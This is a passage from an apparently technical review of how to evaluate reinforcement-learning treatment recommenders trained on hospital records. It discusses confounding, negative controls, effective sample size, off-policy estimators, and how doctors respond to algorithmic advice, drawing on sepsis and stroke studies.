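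*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes newer methods for long sequences of decisions. One assumes that the hidden factor is memoryless, so its value at one decision does not carry over to the next. This excludes one of the most likely confounders in a hospital, because a doctor's impression that a patient is frail may last for the whole stay. Another method subtracts a worst-case penalty at each step.

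### Negative controls

A negative control outcome is an outcome that the treatment cannot affect but that the suspected hidden factor can. If $N$ is such an outcome and exchangeability holds for it, then

$$E[N \mid A=1, X=x] = E[N \mid A=0, X=x]$$

Suppose 20% of the severe patients in the earlier example break a bone within a year, compared with 10% of the mild ones, and the drug has no effect on bones. Fractures then occur in 90 of the 500 treated patients (18%) and 60 of the 500 untreated patients (12%). To an analyst with no record of severity, the drug would seem to increase fractures by half. Since the drug does not affect bones, the groups must differ in some other way.

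The same check can apply to a recommender's whole policy, although this use follows from the definition and is not a published standard. Withholding the drug from everyone would appear to reduce fractures from 15% to 12%. When a policy appears to improve an outcome it cannot affect, the improvement probably comes from a difference between patients, and the policy's apparent effect on deaths is suspect too.

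A negative control exposure is a treatment that cannot affect the outcome but that doctors choose for reasons similar to those for the treatment being studied. If patients who received it still die more often after adjustment, those reasons are probably confounding the comparison. A large trial found that digoxin had no effect on deaths, which makes it close to a negative control for mortality. Its apparent harm in the British records was therefore a clear warning of confounding.

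A negative control that shows no difference is weak reassurance. If severity did not affect fractures, both groups would have the same fracture rate, but the comparison of deaths would be just as wrong. When the control does show a difference, its size is a poor guide to the size of the bias. In this example the fracture rates differ by 6 percentage points, while the estimated effect of the drug on mortality is off by 16.5 points, with an apparent harm of 9 instead of a benefit of 7.5. A control can also show a difference for reasons other than confounding, such as a badly chosen time zero.

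### Checking against a trial in the same records

If a trial has already tested one of the treatments, developers can emulate that trial with the database and adjustment variables they plan to use, and check whether they get the same result. Gutman and colleagues recommend averaging a recommender's estimated effects and comparing the result with published ones. They treat a large difference as a reason to examine how the patients and settings differed, not as proof that the model is wrong.

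The Women's Health Initiative allowed an unusually close comparison because it ran an observational study and a randomised trial in parallel. Kallus and Zhou recount that the observational study suggested a 40–50% reduction in heart disease among hormone users, which the trial contradicted.

Agreement with a trial is limited evidence against hidden confounding. It applies only to the decision the trial tested, and doctors may rely on different unrecorded information for other decisions. It also usually concerns an average effect, while a recommender depends on differences between patients. Suppose a drug raises everyone's chance of recovery by 5 percentage points, but a model estimates a gain of 15 points for half the patients and a loss of 5 for the rest. The average matches the trial, but the model would withhold a helpful drug from half the patients.

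### The stroke registry

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) describes a recommender whose apparent benefit had a very large E-value and then disappeared. Kihun Rhee, an employee of the Seoul medical AI company JLK Inc., used a Korean registry of stroke patients from 20 hospitals. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted since April 2018. A reinforcement learning model chose among six options for preventing further clots, some of which included a statin, in the acute phase and again at discharge.

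The main outcome was disability after three months, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee reversed this scale and divided it by six, so higher scores were better. Fitted Q-evaluation, the method Frost's team used on binned records, estimated that the model's policy scored 0.0069 higher than the doctors' decisions. When Rhee added a penalty for patients who deteriorated in the first three days, the gain increased to 0.0101, with an E-value of 18.37. One point on the original scale equals 0.167 on Rhee's, so even the larger gain was only 6% of a point.

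Rhee then checked how much of this gain came from the patients' initial condition. A second model predicted each patient's disability from 743 features, none of them a treatment, and Rhee subtracted the prediction from the actual disability. Rhee did the same for early deterioration.

| Outcome used in the reward | Gain over doctors (95% confidence interval) | p-value | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|
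| Disability at 3 months | +0.0069 (0.0001 to 0.014) | 0.048 | 4.70 |
| The same, with the penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 (0.006 to 0.014) | 0.0002 | 18.37 |
| Disability at 3 months, minus prediction | +0.0033 (−0.001 to 0.008) | 0.132 | 3.50 |
| Disability and early deterioration, both minus prediction | +0.0025 (−0.002 to 0.007) | 0.291 | 2.65 |
| Disability at 1 year (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 (0.006 to 0.020) | 0.001 | 11.44 |
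| Disability at 1 year, minus prediction | −0.0004 (−0.005 to 0.004) | 0.843 | Not calculated |

Rhee calls the problem reward-embedded confounding. The reward reflects how ill a patient was at the start as well as what the treatment did. Because doctors treat sicker patients differently, a difference in severity can look like an effect of the policy. The E-value could not reveal this because severity was in the registry. An E-value applies only to unrecorded factors and rests on the assumption that the analysis has already adjusted properly for the recorded ones.

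A short calculation helps to locate the fault. If $f(X)$ is the prediction from a patient's initial features, then for any fixed policy

$$E[Y^{\pi(X)} - f(X)] - E[Y - f(X)] = E[Y^{\pi(X)}] - E[Y]$$

Subtracting the prediction can't change a policy's true gain, because both sides of the comparison involve the same patients and the prediction cancels. This also holds for a sequence of decisions. If the estimate changes, either the evaluation had not fully adjusted for the recorded features, or training on the new reward produced a different policy. Rhee's results do not separate these explanations, but an auditor could do so by evaluating the same policy with and without the subtraction.

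The estimates were also unstable. When Rhee subtracted the prediction from disability but left the early-deterioration penalty unchanged, the gain of 0.0101 became a loss of 0.0065. Adjusting the deterioration penalty as well brought the estimate back up to 0.0025. Part of the overall fall at three months may have another cause, because the adjusted reward also omits the original's extra penalty for death and bonus for near-complete recovery. Rhee describes no such difference between the one-year rewards, and the gain disappeared at one year too.

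The E-value of 18.37 is doubtful. Rhee calculated it by dividing the gain by its standard error, and acknowledges that this is not a standard conversion. Other ways of estimating the standard error gave values of 35.79 and 302.43. With this method, a larger study would produce a larger E-value for the same gain. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) describes the usual conversion, which divides the gain by the standard deviation of the outcome to get $d$, then uses $RR \approx \exp(0.91d)$. Disability had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so by a rough calculation the E-value would be about 1.2, too low to suggest that the result was robust to hidden confounding. Rhee's argument about recorded severity does not depend on the E-value, but the registry is a weaker example of a misleading E-value than it first seems.

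Subtracting a prediction might also remove some real benefit. Rhee estimates that it could hide up to 27% of a true effect. Correcting for a loss that large would raise the gain from 0.0033 to about 0.0045, still less than 3% of a point of disability. Separate analyses of the same registry found no significant reduction in repeat ischaemic strokes (those caused by a clot) for any of the three treatment comparisons. Patients on two antiplatelet drugs died less often. Rhee considers this consistent with earlier trials, but those trials mainly found fewer new strokes, which the registry did not show.

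These results come from one registry of specialist Korean hospitals that mostly followed guidelines, so a model had little room to improve on the doctors. The problem was also barely sequential, because 98.3% of the features available to the model were almost unchanged between the two decisions. Rhee tested the adjusted rewards with only one of five learning algorithms and has not validated the procedure on other data. Rhee also notes that Komorowski's team reported no such check for the AI Clinician, whose reward was survival or death. We don't know whether the AI Clinician's estimated advantage would have remained after such a check.

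## Has anyone been treated the way the model recommends?

Even if the records contain everything the doctors knew, they may not include any patients who were treated as the model recommends. Estimates of a policy's value depend on the patients who happened to receive the treatment it would have chosen. If there were only three such patients, a weighted estimate would depend entirely on their outcomes. The positivity condition is meant to rule this out, but a model that makes a series of recommendations for each patient can come close to violating it even in a very large database, because few patients may have received the recommended treatment at every step.

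### Never, or hardly ever

Doctors do not give clot-dissolving drugs to patients with a bleed in the brain. If a model recommended the drugs for such a patient, no database would show how similar patients fared on them. This is a structural violation of positivity. A practical violation occurs when doctors sometimes give the treatment, but so rarely that the sample has few cases or none. A larger sample can fix a practical violation but not a structural one (Xu, Gruber and van der Laan, 2026, *Investigating Targeting Strategies and Truncation in TMLE for the Average Treatment Effect*).

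The records alone may not show whether doctors never give a treatment or only rarely give it. Suppose doctors give a high dose of a vasopressor to 1 in 200 patients whose blood pressure is nearly normal. A sample of 400 such patients has about a 13% chance of containing no case, and would then look just like a sample from a hospital that forbids the practice. An auditor has to ask the doctors. If they would never do it, the developers must exclude those patients or have the model defer to the doctors. If they occasionally do it, the developers can look for more records.

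Repeated decisions create structural violations that are harder to see. For example, doctors may sometimes withhold fluid from a patient in shock for four hours, but never for a whole day. In that case, a policy that recommends withholding fluid for six four-hour periods in a row has no precedent, even though each recommendation on its own does.

### Why departures from practice have the thinnest evidence

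For a choice between two treatments, Xu and van der Laan (2026), in *Adaptive Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Mean Potential Outcome*, use a decomposition of policy value that gives the gain over current practice as

$$V(\pi) - E[Y] = E\big[(\pi(X) - e(X))\,\tau(X)\big]$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the recommended treatment, 0 or 1, $e(x)$ is the share of similar patients whose doctors chose treatment 1, and $\tau(x)$ is the average effect of treatment 1 compared with treatment 0. If doctors choose treatment 1 for 95% of a group, recommending it to everyone in the group gains 0.05 times the effect. If doctors choose it for 5%, the gain is 0.95 times the effect, but only one patient in 20 received treatment 1, which leaves less data for estimating the effect.

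Suppose a model recommends a drug for all of 1,000 patients. Doctors gave it to 450 of the 500 patients in group A and to 50 of the 500 in group B. Following the model would change the treatment of 500 patients, 450 of them in group B. The only evidence in the records of how group B patients do on the drug comes from the 50 who got it. Those 50 may also be unusual, because doctors often have a reason for departing from the normal treatment. If nobody recorded that reason, the estimate for group B has hidden confounding as well as little data behind it.

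### Importance weighting

Importance weighting makes patients whose treatment matched the policy stand in for everybody else. As before, let $\mu(a \mid h)$ be the probability that doctors give treatment $a$ to a patient with history $h$, and $\pi(a \mid h)$ the probability that the policy does. Under the doctors, the probability of a whole course of $K$ decisions is

$$P(x_1)\prod_{k=1}^{K} \mu(a_k \mid h_k)\,P(x_{k+1} \mid h_k, a_k)$$

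where $x_{k+1}$ is what the next readings show, or the outcome after the last decision. If the four causal conditions hold, replacing $\mu$ with $\pi$ gives the probability of the same course under the policy. Dividing the second by the first cancels every term that describes how patients respond, and leaves the weight

$$w = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\pi(a_k \mid h_k)}{\mu(a_k \mid h_k)}$$

The policy's value is then $V(\pi) = E[wY]$. Analysts usually estimate it with the weighted average $\sum_i w_i Y_i / \sum_i w_i$, which always lies within the range of the recorded outcomes.

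The cancellation is useful because it removes the need for a model of the disease. But if the policy always recommends exactly one treatment, $\pi$ is 0 for every other treatment, so a patient whose doctor departed from the policy even once has a weight of zero. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) describes the method as sub-sampling the courses of treatment that match the recommendations.

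### How many patients are left

The effective sample size measures how much information survives the weighting. If outcomes are independent and all have variance $\sigma^2$, the weighted average has variance $\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2 / (\sum_i w_i)^2$. An ordinary average of $m$ patients has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives

$$m = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example, each of the 450 treated patients in group A counts as 1/0.9 = 1.11 patients, and each of the 50 in group B counts as 1/0.1 = 10. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 5,556, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/5,556 = 180, although 500 patients got the recommended drug.

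This is tolerable with one decision, but the number of usable patients shrinks geometrically as the number of decisions grows. The table starts with 10,000 patients and a fixed policy, on the assumption that doctors agree with the policy equally often at every decision and for every kind of patient. Patients whose treatment matches the policy at every decision then all have the same weight, so their number is also the effective sample size.

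| Doctors agree at each decision | Full matches after 10 decisions | After 18 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 5,990 | about 3,970 | about 3,580 |
| 80% | about 1,070 | about 180 | about 115 |
| 50% | about 10 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |

The AI Clinician's training data contained up to 18 decisions per patient. In practice, agreement also varies between decisions, which reduces the effective sample size. If doctors agree 95% of the time at half the decisions and 65% at the other half, in random order, the average is still 80% and about 115 patients still match after 20 decisions, but their weights now differ, so the effective sample size is about 56.

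The effective sample size can be large even when there is a structural violation. If doctors always gave the drug in group A and never in group B, the 500 treated patients would all have equal weights and the effective sample size would be 500, but the estimate would describe only group A.

### From a few dozen patients to two

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, warned that a sepsis policy tested on 3,855 patients had an effective sample size of only a few dozen. Komorowski and Celi, who had led the AI Clinician study, co-wrote the paper. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, which contains the underlying analysis, had tried four weighting-based estimators and judged all of them unreliable for sepsis.

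Later studies have the same problem. In Rhee's stroke registry the effective sample was 0.21% of the patients, so Rhee used fitted Q-evaluation instead of weighting. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to imitate doctors' choices among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. At each decision the system samples eight suggestions from this model, and a second model, trained on survival, picks one. On a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival, discounted for time, the policy scored 0.881 on 500 test patients against 0.667 for the doctors. But its effective sample size was 1.9, and by the end of treatment one patient accounted for two-thirds of the total weight.

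The 95% confidence interval for the policy's advantage, 0.091 to 0.300, does not reflect this. Pei's team calculated it by resampling the 500 patients while keeping the fitted models fixed. Resampling only reuses patients already in the sample, so it cannot show how much the result would change with other matching patients. Pei and colleagues report the diagnostics and say that the low effective sample size limits what the estimate can mean. They also cite *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium in critically ill patients* (2024), where the effective sample size was 3.33 patients out of 2,531 admissions.

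A very small effective sample size makes a policy's score uncertain and can also bias the choice of policy. Among Sun and Tang's validation patients, estimated values were close to the maximum of 100 where the effective sample size was smallest and fell as it grew. The likely explanation is that about 94% of the patients in their data survived. If an estimate depends on two patients, there is a nearly 90% chance that both survived and the policy gets an almost perfect score. Developers who try hundreds of policies and keep the one with the highest score will therefore tend to select policies with almost no evidence behind them. Sun and Tang guarded against this by requiring a minimum effective sample size during selection, but some policies still fell short on the test patients. Of the eight policies they tested on two-hour windows, the one with the highest weighted estimate (96.9, compared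 with 94.1 for the doctors) had an effective sample size of 2.2.

Their results also show that the effective sample shrinks as the number of decisions grows. In the more stable of their two training setups, the selected policies had effective samples of 26 to 50 when the test records used one-hour windows and 306 to 341 when they used eight-hour windows, which leave fewer chances for the doctor and the policy to disagree. But long windows also hide what the doctor was responding to, as Frost and colleagues found with insulin, so developers cannot simply lengthen them to get a large enough effective sample.

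The kidney model by Gutman and colleagues had a much easier task, with only two treatments and one decision. Its overlap region ended at a propensity score of 0.9, so no patient could count as more than ten patients.

### Which model of the doctors?

Hospital records show which treatment a doctor gave but not how likely the doctor was to give it, so analysts have to estimate that probability, $\mu$, and every weight depends on the estimate. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) compared ways of estimating it for sepsis. Neural networks gave badly calibrated probabilities, meaning that the probabilities did not match how often doctors gave the treatments. A much simpler method, which finds the most similar past patients and counts how often their doctors gave each treatment, was better calibrated and led to better evaluations.

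Calibration errors multiply across decisions, just as the weights do. Suppose doctors agree with the policy 80% of the time for all patients, but the analyst's model estimates 90% for half of them. After 20 decisions, the weights for that half are too small by a factor of $(0.9/0.8)^{20} \approx 10.5$, so the estimate is based almost entirely on the other half.

The effective sample size depends on this choice too. Sun and Tang used both kinds of model to train policies but only the look-up method to evaluate them, because the neural network gave low effective sample sizes. An effective sample size therefore means little unless developers also report which model of the doctors they used.

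Pei's team trained a neural network to imitate the doctors and evaluated it as if it were a recommender. They used a second network of the same design, trained separately, to estimate the probabilities of the doctors' choices. A policy that copies current practice should have an effective sample size near 500, but this one had 2.46. Small differences between the two models, including a setting that made the imitator favour common choices more strongly, were enough to ruin the estimate over about ten decisions. A low effective sample size therefore makes the weighted estimate worthless, but it does not prove that the policy departs radically from practice.

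### Trimming and capping

The oldest remedy for extreme weights is either to trim, dropping patients whose propensity scores are too close to 0 or 1, or to truncate, capping the weights. Suppose that in the two-group example 80% of group A and 40% of group B would recover on the drug, so the true policy value is 60%.

| Method | Effective sample size | Estimated recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 180 | 60% |
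| Weights capped at 5 | 312 | 67% |
| Group B trimmed | 450 | 80% |

The effective sample size rises as the estimate moves away from the truth. Capping biases the estimate because it gives group B a third of the total weight, although the group contains half the patients. Trimming leaves only group A, where doctors already did what the model recommends, so the estimate is correct for that group but doesn't cover group B. This can be reasonable if the model also defers for the trimmed patients, but it is misleading if developers then use the model on everyone.

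The choice of cap is partly a matter of judgment. For the average effect of a single treatment, Xu and colleagues tested rules that keep the estimated probability of a treatment at or above $c/(\sqrt{n}\,\ln n)$ in a sample of $n$ patients. Values of $c$ of 5 or 6 worked well in many of their simulations, though the best value varied. With $c = 5$, no patient counts for more than about 44 patients in a sample of 1,000, or 184 in a sample of 10,000. They also warn that the usual formula can underestimate the standard error when patients with very large weights are rare, because the sample may have missed a few of them. These rules were not designed for weights multiplied over 20 decisions.

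Developers can also soften the policy they evaluate. Sun and Tang scored policies that follow the model 90% of the time and the doctors' estimated habits the other 10%. When a doctor disagrees with the model, this multiplies the patient's weight by 0.1 at that decision instead of by 0. The resulting value is for the mixture, which no hospital intends to use.

Pei's team tested their policy on 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing. They mixed each policy with the local doctors' estimated behaviour until the weights met fixed limits, and cut the 25 possible treatments to five vasopressor levels. The weights became stable, and the policy's advantage over the doctors fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. Under the same constraint, a policy that chose doses at random scored 0.330, the same as the doctors, probably because so much of the evaluated policy was the doctors' own behaviour.

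### Predicting outcomes instead

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids weights altogether. Working backwards from the final decision, analysts fit a model $\hat Q_K(h,a)$ that predicts the outcome from the patient's history and last treatment. They then fit a model for each earlier decision, using the later model's prediction as its target:

$$\hat Q_k(h,a) \approx E\big[\hat Q_{k+1}(H_{k+1}, \pi(H_{k+1})) \mid H_k = h, A_k = a\big]$$

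The estimated policy value is the average of $\hat Q_1(H_1, \pi(H_1))$ over all patients, including those whose doctors disagreed with the policy, so the confidence intervals are usually narrow.

The term $\pi(H_{k+1})$ requires the model to predict, at every step, what would happen under the recommended treatment, even if no similar patient received it. Suppose similar patients survived 60% of the time with no drug, 70% with a low dose and 80% with a medium dose, and nobody got a high dose. A straight line through these points predicts 90% survival at the high dose. If that dose is toxic, the true figure might be 50%, but the records would contain no evidence of the error. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same danger for recommenders that learn from fixed records, since value-based learning can greatly overrate treatments with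 little support in the data. A policy trained to maximize predicted value will tend to select these overrated treatments.

For this reason, developers should not use the recommender's own predictions as evidence of its value. In about 450 training runs on the stroke registry, Rhee found that these predictions were 5 to 131 times larger than estimates from fitted Q-evaluation. A separately fitted model is better but can still be wrong. In Pei's data, 15.2% of the test patients died after about ten decisions each, so a rough calculation gives the doctors an average score of 0.64. The estimate from fitted Q-evaluation was 0.567. That error of about 0.07, on the only policy whose results are known, is more than half the 0.118 advantage that the same method estimated for the new policy.

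Xu and van der Laan propose a compromise for single decisions. They fit a flexible but limited model of the treatment effect and use it to calculate policy value without dividing by small probabilities. In simulations with poor overlap, this gave smaller errors and more reliable confidence intervals than standard methods. One version estimates the value the policy would have if the fitted effect model were right. If that model describes the rare patients badly, the narrow interval is for a different value from the one the hospital wanted.

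### Doubly robust estimates

Doubly robust methods start with the predicted outcome and use weighted patients to correct it. For a single decision, let $Q$ be the true average outcome under the recommended treatment for patients with given features, $\hat Q$ the prediction, $\mu$ the true probability that doctors give that treatment, and $\hat\mu$ the estimate. With the fitted models held fixed, a short calculation gives the bias:

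$$E\left[\left(\frac{\mu}{\hat\mu} - 1\right)\left(Q - \hat Q\right)\right]$$

If either model is right, one of the brackets is zero and the bias disappears. If the true probability of receiving the recommended treatment is 0.05 and the estimate is 0.10, half of the prediction error remains. If doctors never give that treatment, $\mu$ is 0 and the whole prediction error remains, because there are no patients whose outcomes could correct it. The formula covers only bias, not variance. With an effective sample size of two, a doubly robust estimate is roughly the prediction plus a correction based on two patients.

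Pei's results show how erratic that correction can be. For a policy that chose doses at random, the doubly robust estimate was −1.498, which is impossible because the scale's minimum is −1. Fitted Q-evaluation gave the same policy +0.395. Pei and colleagues treat agreement between the two methods as more informative than either alone. That is reasonable up to a point, but the doubly robust estimate uses the same fitted Q predictions, so the two can agree because they share an error.

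### Staying close to current practice

Instead of repairing the evaluation, developers can train a recommender to avoid treatments that the records do not cover. One common method, as Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Position*, chooses the policy that maximises

$$E\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,q(s,a) - \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\mu(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

where $s$ is the patient's state, $q(s,a)$ is the predicted long-run score of treatment $a$, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the doctors'. The penalty is infinite for any treatment that doctors never give in that state, which excludes structural violations if the estimate of $\mu$ is right. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the policy closer to what doctors already do. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) restricts a policy to treatments observed in the data,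 and the methods it compared on sepsis patients had effective samples of roughly 200 to 380.

However, such a recommender can only rearrange existing practice. Gottesman and colleagues accept this limit and conclude that learning from records will be most reliable for refining existing treatment, not for discovering new approaches. Caution at each decision also doesn't guarantee an adequate sample over a whole course of treatment. Pei's policy chose only among suggestions from a model that imitates doctors, and still ended with an effective sample size of 1.9 patients. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* reports that conservative Q-learning, a popular method that lowers the scores of unusual treatments, can still give high scores to treatments with weak support in the data.

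### When random doses win

Luo and colleagues ran more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis records to see how much a policy's apparent quality depends on the choices described above. The ranking of the learning algorithms changed with the evaluation method and the definition of a good outcome. In some combinations, random dosing scored higher than the learned policies. Many earlier studies could not have detected this because they included neither a random policy nor a simple imitation of doctors for comparison.

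A random policy may win because the evaluation is too noisy to tell good policies from bad ones, or because the dose hardly seems to matter in the records. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a simulator built from records of this kind, is an example of the second case. Random doses earned an average score of 0.78, the same as the doctors' estimated policy, while the best possible policy earned 0.88. *ICU-Sepsis* attributes this to how few poor decisions the original records contain. Hidden confounding could also contribute, since a simulator built from confounded records would reproduce the confounding. Under either explanation, a learned policy that fails to beat random doses has not been shown to have learned how to treat sepsis.

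### What an auditor should ask to see

There is no accepted minimum effective sample size. Sun and Tang set their cut-offs by hand. At the Beijing hospital, Pei's team required an effective sample size of at least 10% of the validation patients, and never less than ten. They also allowed no patient more than 10% of the total weight unless the sample was too small for that. A percentage alone is a weak standard, because 10% of 500 patients is only 50 people, and if 85% of them survived, the 95% confidence interval for the survival rate would be about 10 percentage points either way. It makes more sense to choose the smallest improvement that would matter to patients and calculate the effective sample size needed to detect it.

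An auditor can ask the developers for most of the following from their existing files. The list combines practices from these studies with inferences from the formulas.

- The effective sample size at every decision, next to the number of test patients, and the share of the total weight held by the single most heavily weighted patient.
- The same figures before any capping, trimming or softening, with the policy value recalculated under several caps. If the developers evaluated a mixture with the doctors' behaviour, they should say how much of it was the model.
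- A calibration check on the model of the doctors, and the results under at least one other reasonable model.
- The average age, severity and other starting features of the patients before and after weighting. Correct weights leave these averages unchanged in a large sample, because a policy cannot alter what was true before its first decision. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) applies a check of this kind to sepsis policies with up to 18 decisions.
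- Scores for a random policy, an imitation of the doctors and a simple rule such as the same dose for everyone, all from the same evaluation method. The method should also reproduce the known average outcome of current practice.
- A list of the situations in which the model most often disagrees with doctors, with the number of patients in each who actually received what it recommends, and what happened to them.

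Doctors can read the last item without using statistics. If the model's largest predicted gain comes from withholding fluid in a situation where four patients in the database went without it, a doctor can open those four records and see why they weren't given fluid.

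## Is the treatment in the records the treatment the advice would produce?

A hospital that installs a treatment recommender can get different results from those in the records, even if the developers handled timing, hidden confounding and overlap well and know how past patients fared on each treatment. The hospital's doctors may carry out the treatment differently from the doctors in the records, or they may ignore the advice. If they follow it, the hospital may run out of beds. These are one problem for the hospital, because in each case the advice leads to something other than what the developers evaluated. Textbooks treat them separately, as failures of consistency, interference and transportability.

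### One label, several treatments

Consistency requires a treatment's name to refer to a single treatment, or at least that any variation makes no difference to patients. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) calls the second condition treatment-variation irrelevance. Dose and accompanying drugs are obvious sources of variation, and the paper adds starting time, so a vasopressor begun at 08:00 and the same drug begun at noon may count as two versions of one treatment. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) gives the example of an operation whose result depends strongly on the clinician's skill.

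The treatment itself may also vary in quality. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* points out that donor livers differ, so "transplant" covers many treatments, but it treats going without a transplant as a single option. That simplification would not work for sepsis, where patients who get no vasopressor may get a lot of fluid or very little.

An invented example shows how advice can change the mix of treatment versions. Without surgery, 8% of patients with some condition die. When experienced surgeons operate, 4% of patients die, compared with 14% of similar patients when new surgeons operate. In the records, experienced surgeons did 80 of every 100 operations, so mortality after surgery was 6%, 2 percentage points lower than without it. A model trained on these records recommends surgery more often, and following its advice doubles the number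 of operations. The experienced surgeons have no spare time, so new surgeons now do 120 of every 200 operations. Mortality after surgery rises to 10%, which is worse than not operating, even though the 6% was correct for the operations in the records.

### Does a vague treatment have an effect?

Hernán argues that some familiar causal questions are badly posed, such as "what is the effect of obesity on mortality?" *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes the reasoning from an earlier paper by Hernán and Taubman. Records may show that someone had a body mass index of 20 but not how they reached it. Exercise and liposuction could both lower a person's index to 20, with different effects on how long they live. The outcome "if this person's index were 20" is therefore too vague to be a potential outcome, and any effect calculated from it is vague too. By the same argument, surgery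 in the example has no defined effect until someone specifies who operates.

Critics think this rules out too much. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that epidemiologists could no longer call obesity or high cholesterol a cause, although they have long studied such causes successfully. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* describes a framework in which causal relations exist whether or not anyone intervenes, and interventions are just a convenient way to investigate them. Developers of a recommender don't have to settle this dispute. Their model recommends an action to a doctor, so either way they need to know what that action was in the records.

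A more practical reply is to accept that the estimate describes a mixture. Let $K$ be the version a patient received and $Y^k$ the outcome they would have under version $k$. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) sets out the theory. If the recorded features account for who got which version, and each version is itself well defined, then

$$E[Y \mid A=a, X=x] = \sum_k E[Y^k \mid X=x]\,P(K=k \mid A=a, X=x)$$

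The right-hand side is what the average outcome would be if each patient received a version of the treatment drawn at random from the mix that similar patients got. It is well defined, and analysts can estimate it without knowing what the versions were.

The drawback is that the causal interpretation applies only where the versions occur in the same proportions as in the sample (*Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, 2019). In the surgery example, mortality after surgery is $4 + 10s$ percent, where $s$ is the share of operations done by new surgeons, so surgery is the better choice only when $s$ is below 0.4. The mixture reply gives the estimate a meaning, but a hospital still has to check its own mix of versions before using it.

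Advice can change how a treatment is carried out even when the same doctors treat the same patients. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* notes that the consistency assumption requires a treatment to have the same effect whether a person is given it or chooses it. A mother who decides to breastfeed may continue for longer than one who starts because somebody told her to. By inference, a doctor who chose a high dose on their own judgment may have watched the patient more closely than one who gives it because an AI recommended it.

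When nobody recorded which version of the treatment patients received, *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) offers a method for estimating a range for the effect instead of a single number. The method also applies to randomised experiments, because patients may not receive exactly the treatment that researchers assign. In the surgery example, an analyst who knew the results for both groups of surgeons but nothing about who would operate could say only that mortality would be between 4% and 14%.

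### From advice to treatment

Suppose a model recommends a drug to 1,000 patients, and the drug cuts their mortality by 5 percentage points on average. Doctors would give it to 300 of them without the advice and to 700 with it. Treating all 1,000 instead of none would save 50 lives, but the advice changes the treatment of only 400. If those 400 benefit as much as the rest, the advice saves 20 lives, which lowers mortality among the 1,000 by 2 percentage points.

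Patients treated only because of the advice may well benefit less, because doctors probably already treat those who stand to gain most. The last two columns of the table have the same average effect.

| Patients | Number | Lives saved by treating them, equal benefit | Lives saved by treating them, unequal benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated with or without the advice | 300 | 15 | 30 |
| Treated only because of the advice | 400 | 20 | 8 |
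| Untreated even with the advice | 300 | 15 | 12 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

Only the second row counts towards the effect of the advice, so in the last column the model saves 8 lives, not 20. In the earlier notation, where $D(1)$ and $D(0)$ are the doctor's choices with and without the advice,

$$E[Y^{D(1)} - Y^{D(0)}] = E\big[(D(1) - D(0))(Y^1 - Y^0)\big]$$

Multiplying the average effect by the change in treatment rates is correct only if the two brackets are uncorrelated.

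The table also assumes that nobody withholds the drug because a model recommended it. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) sorts people's responses into ignoring a recommendation, complying with it, defying it, and changing their decision whenever any recommendation appears, and assumes that the last two never happen. That assumption is reasonable for a sensible model, but treatment rates alone can't confirm it. A rise from 300 to 700 treated patients could be 450 patients gaining the drug and 50 losing it.

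McLaughlin and Spiess also assume that advice affects the outcome only through the decision. They say this fails if the advice changes how someone carries out the decision, such as when they act or how much effort they put in. Suppose an alert leads doctors to give the drug four hours sooner. Then the 300 patients who would have got it anyway also receive a different version of the treatment, and the calculation above misses any benefit or harm to them.

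The figure of 700 also applies to only one model. According to McLaughlin and Spiess, people's response to a recommendation can depend on the whole pattern of recommendations, since advice to treat everybody carries less information than advice to treat a few. So developers who update a model can't assume that doctors will follow the new version as often as the old one.

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, measured how advice changes decisions in court. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* analyses 1,891 interim cases in which a judge either demanded cash bail from an arrested person or released them without a deposit. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw a risk-scoring system's recommendation. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when it was shown and 69.9% when it was hidden.

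The advice changed decisions but did not make them significantly more accurate. A decision counted as an error if the judge demanded bail from someone who would have behaved well after release, or released someone who would not have. Applying the score automatically would have led to more unnecessary bail, so the judge's frequent disagreement with it probably prevented some mistakes. However, the judge saw cases both with and without the score, and experience of the score could have influenced the decisions made without it. Wang and Baiocchi report that an earlier analysis of the trial found no sign of this but may have had too few cases to detect it.

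Other comparisons are not much more encouraging. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles, only 16 of which found that people with an algorithm's help outperformed both the algorithm alone and unaided people. In their own online experiment, volunteers made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with different kinds of advice. They did best with an algorithm built on the assumption that people follow advice only where they are unsure, outperforming both unaided people and all of the algorithms alone.

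### When the doctor knows more than the model

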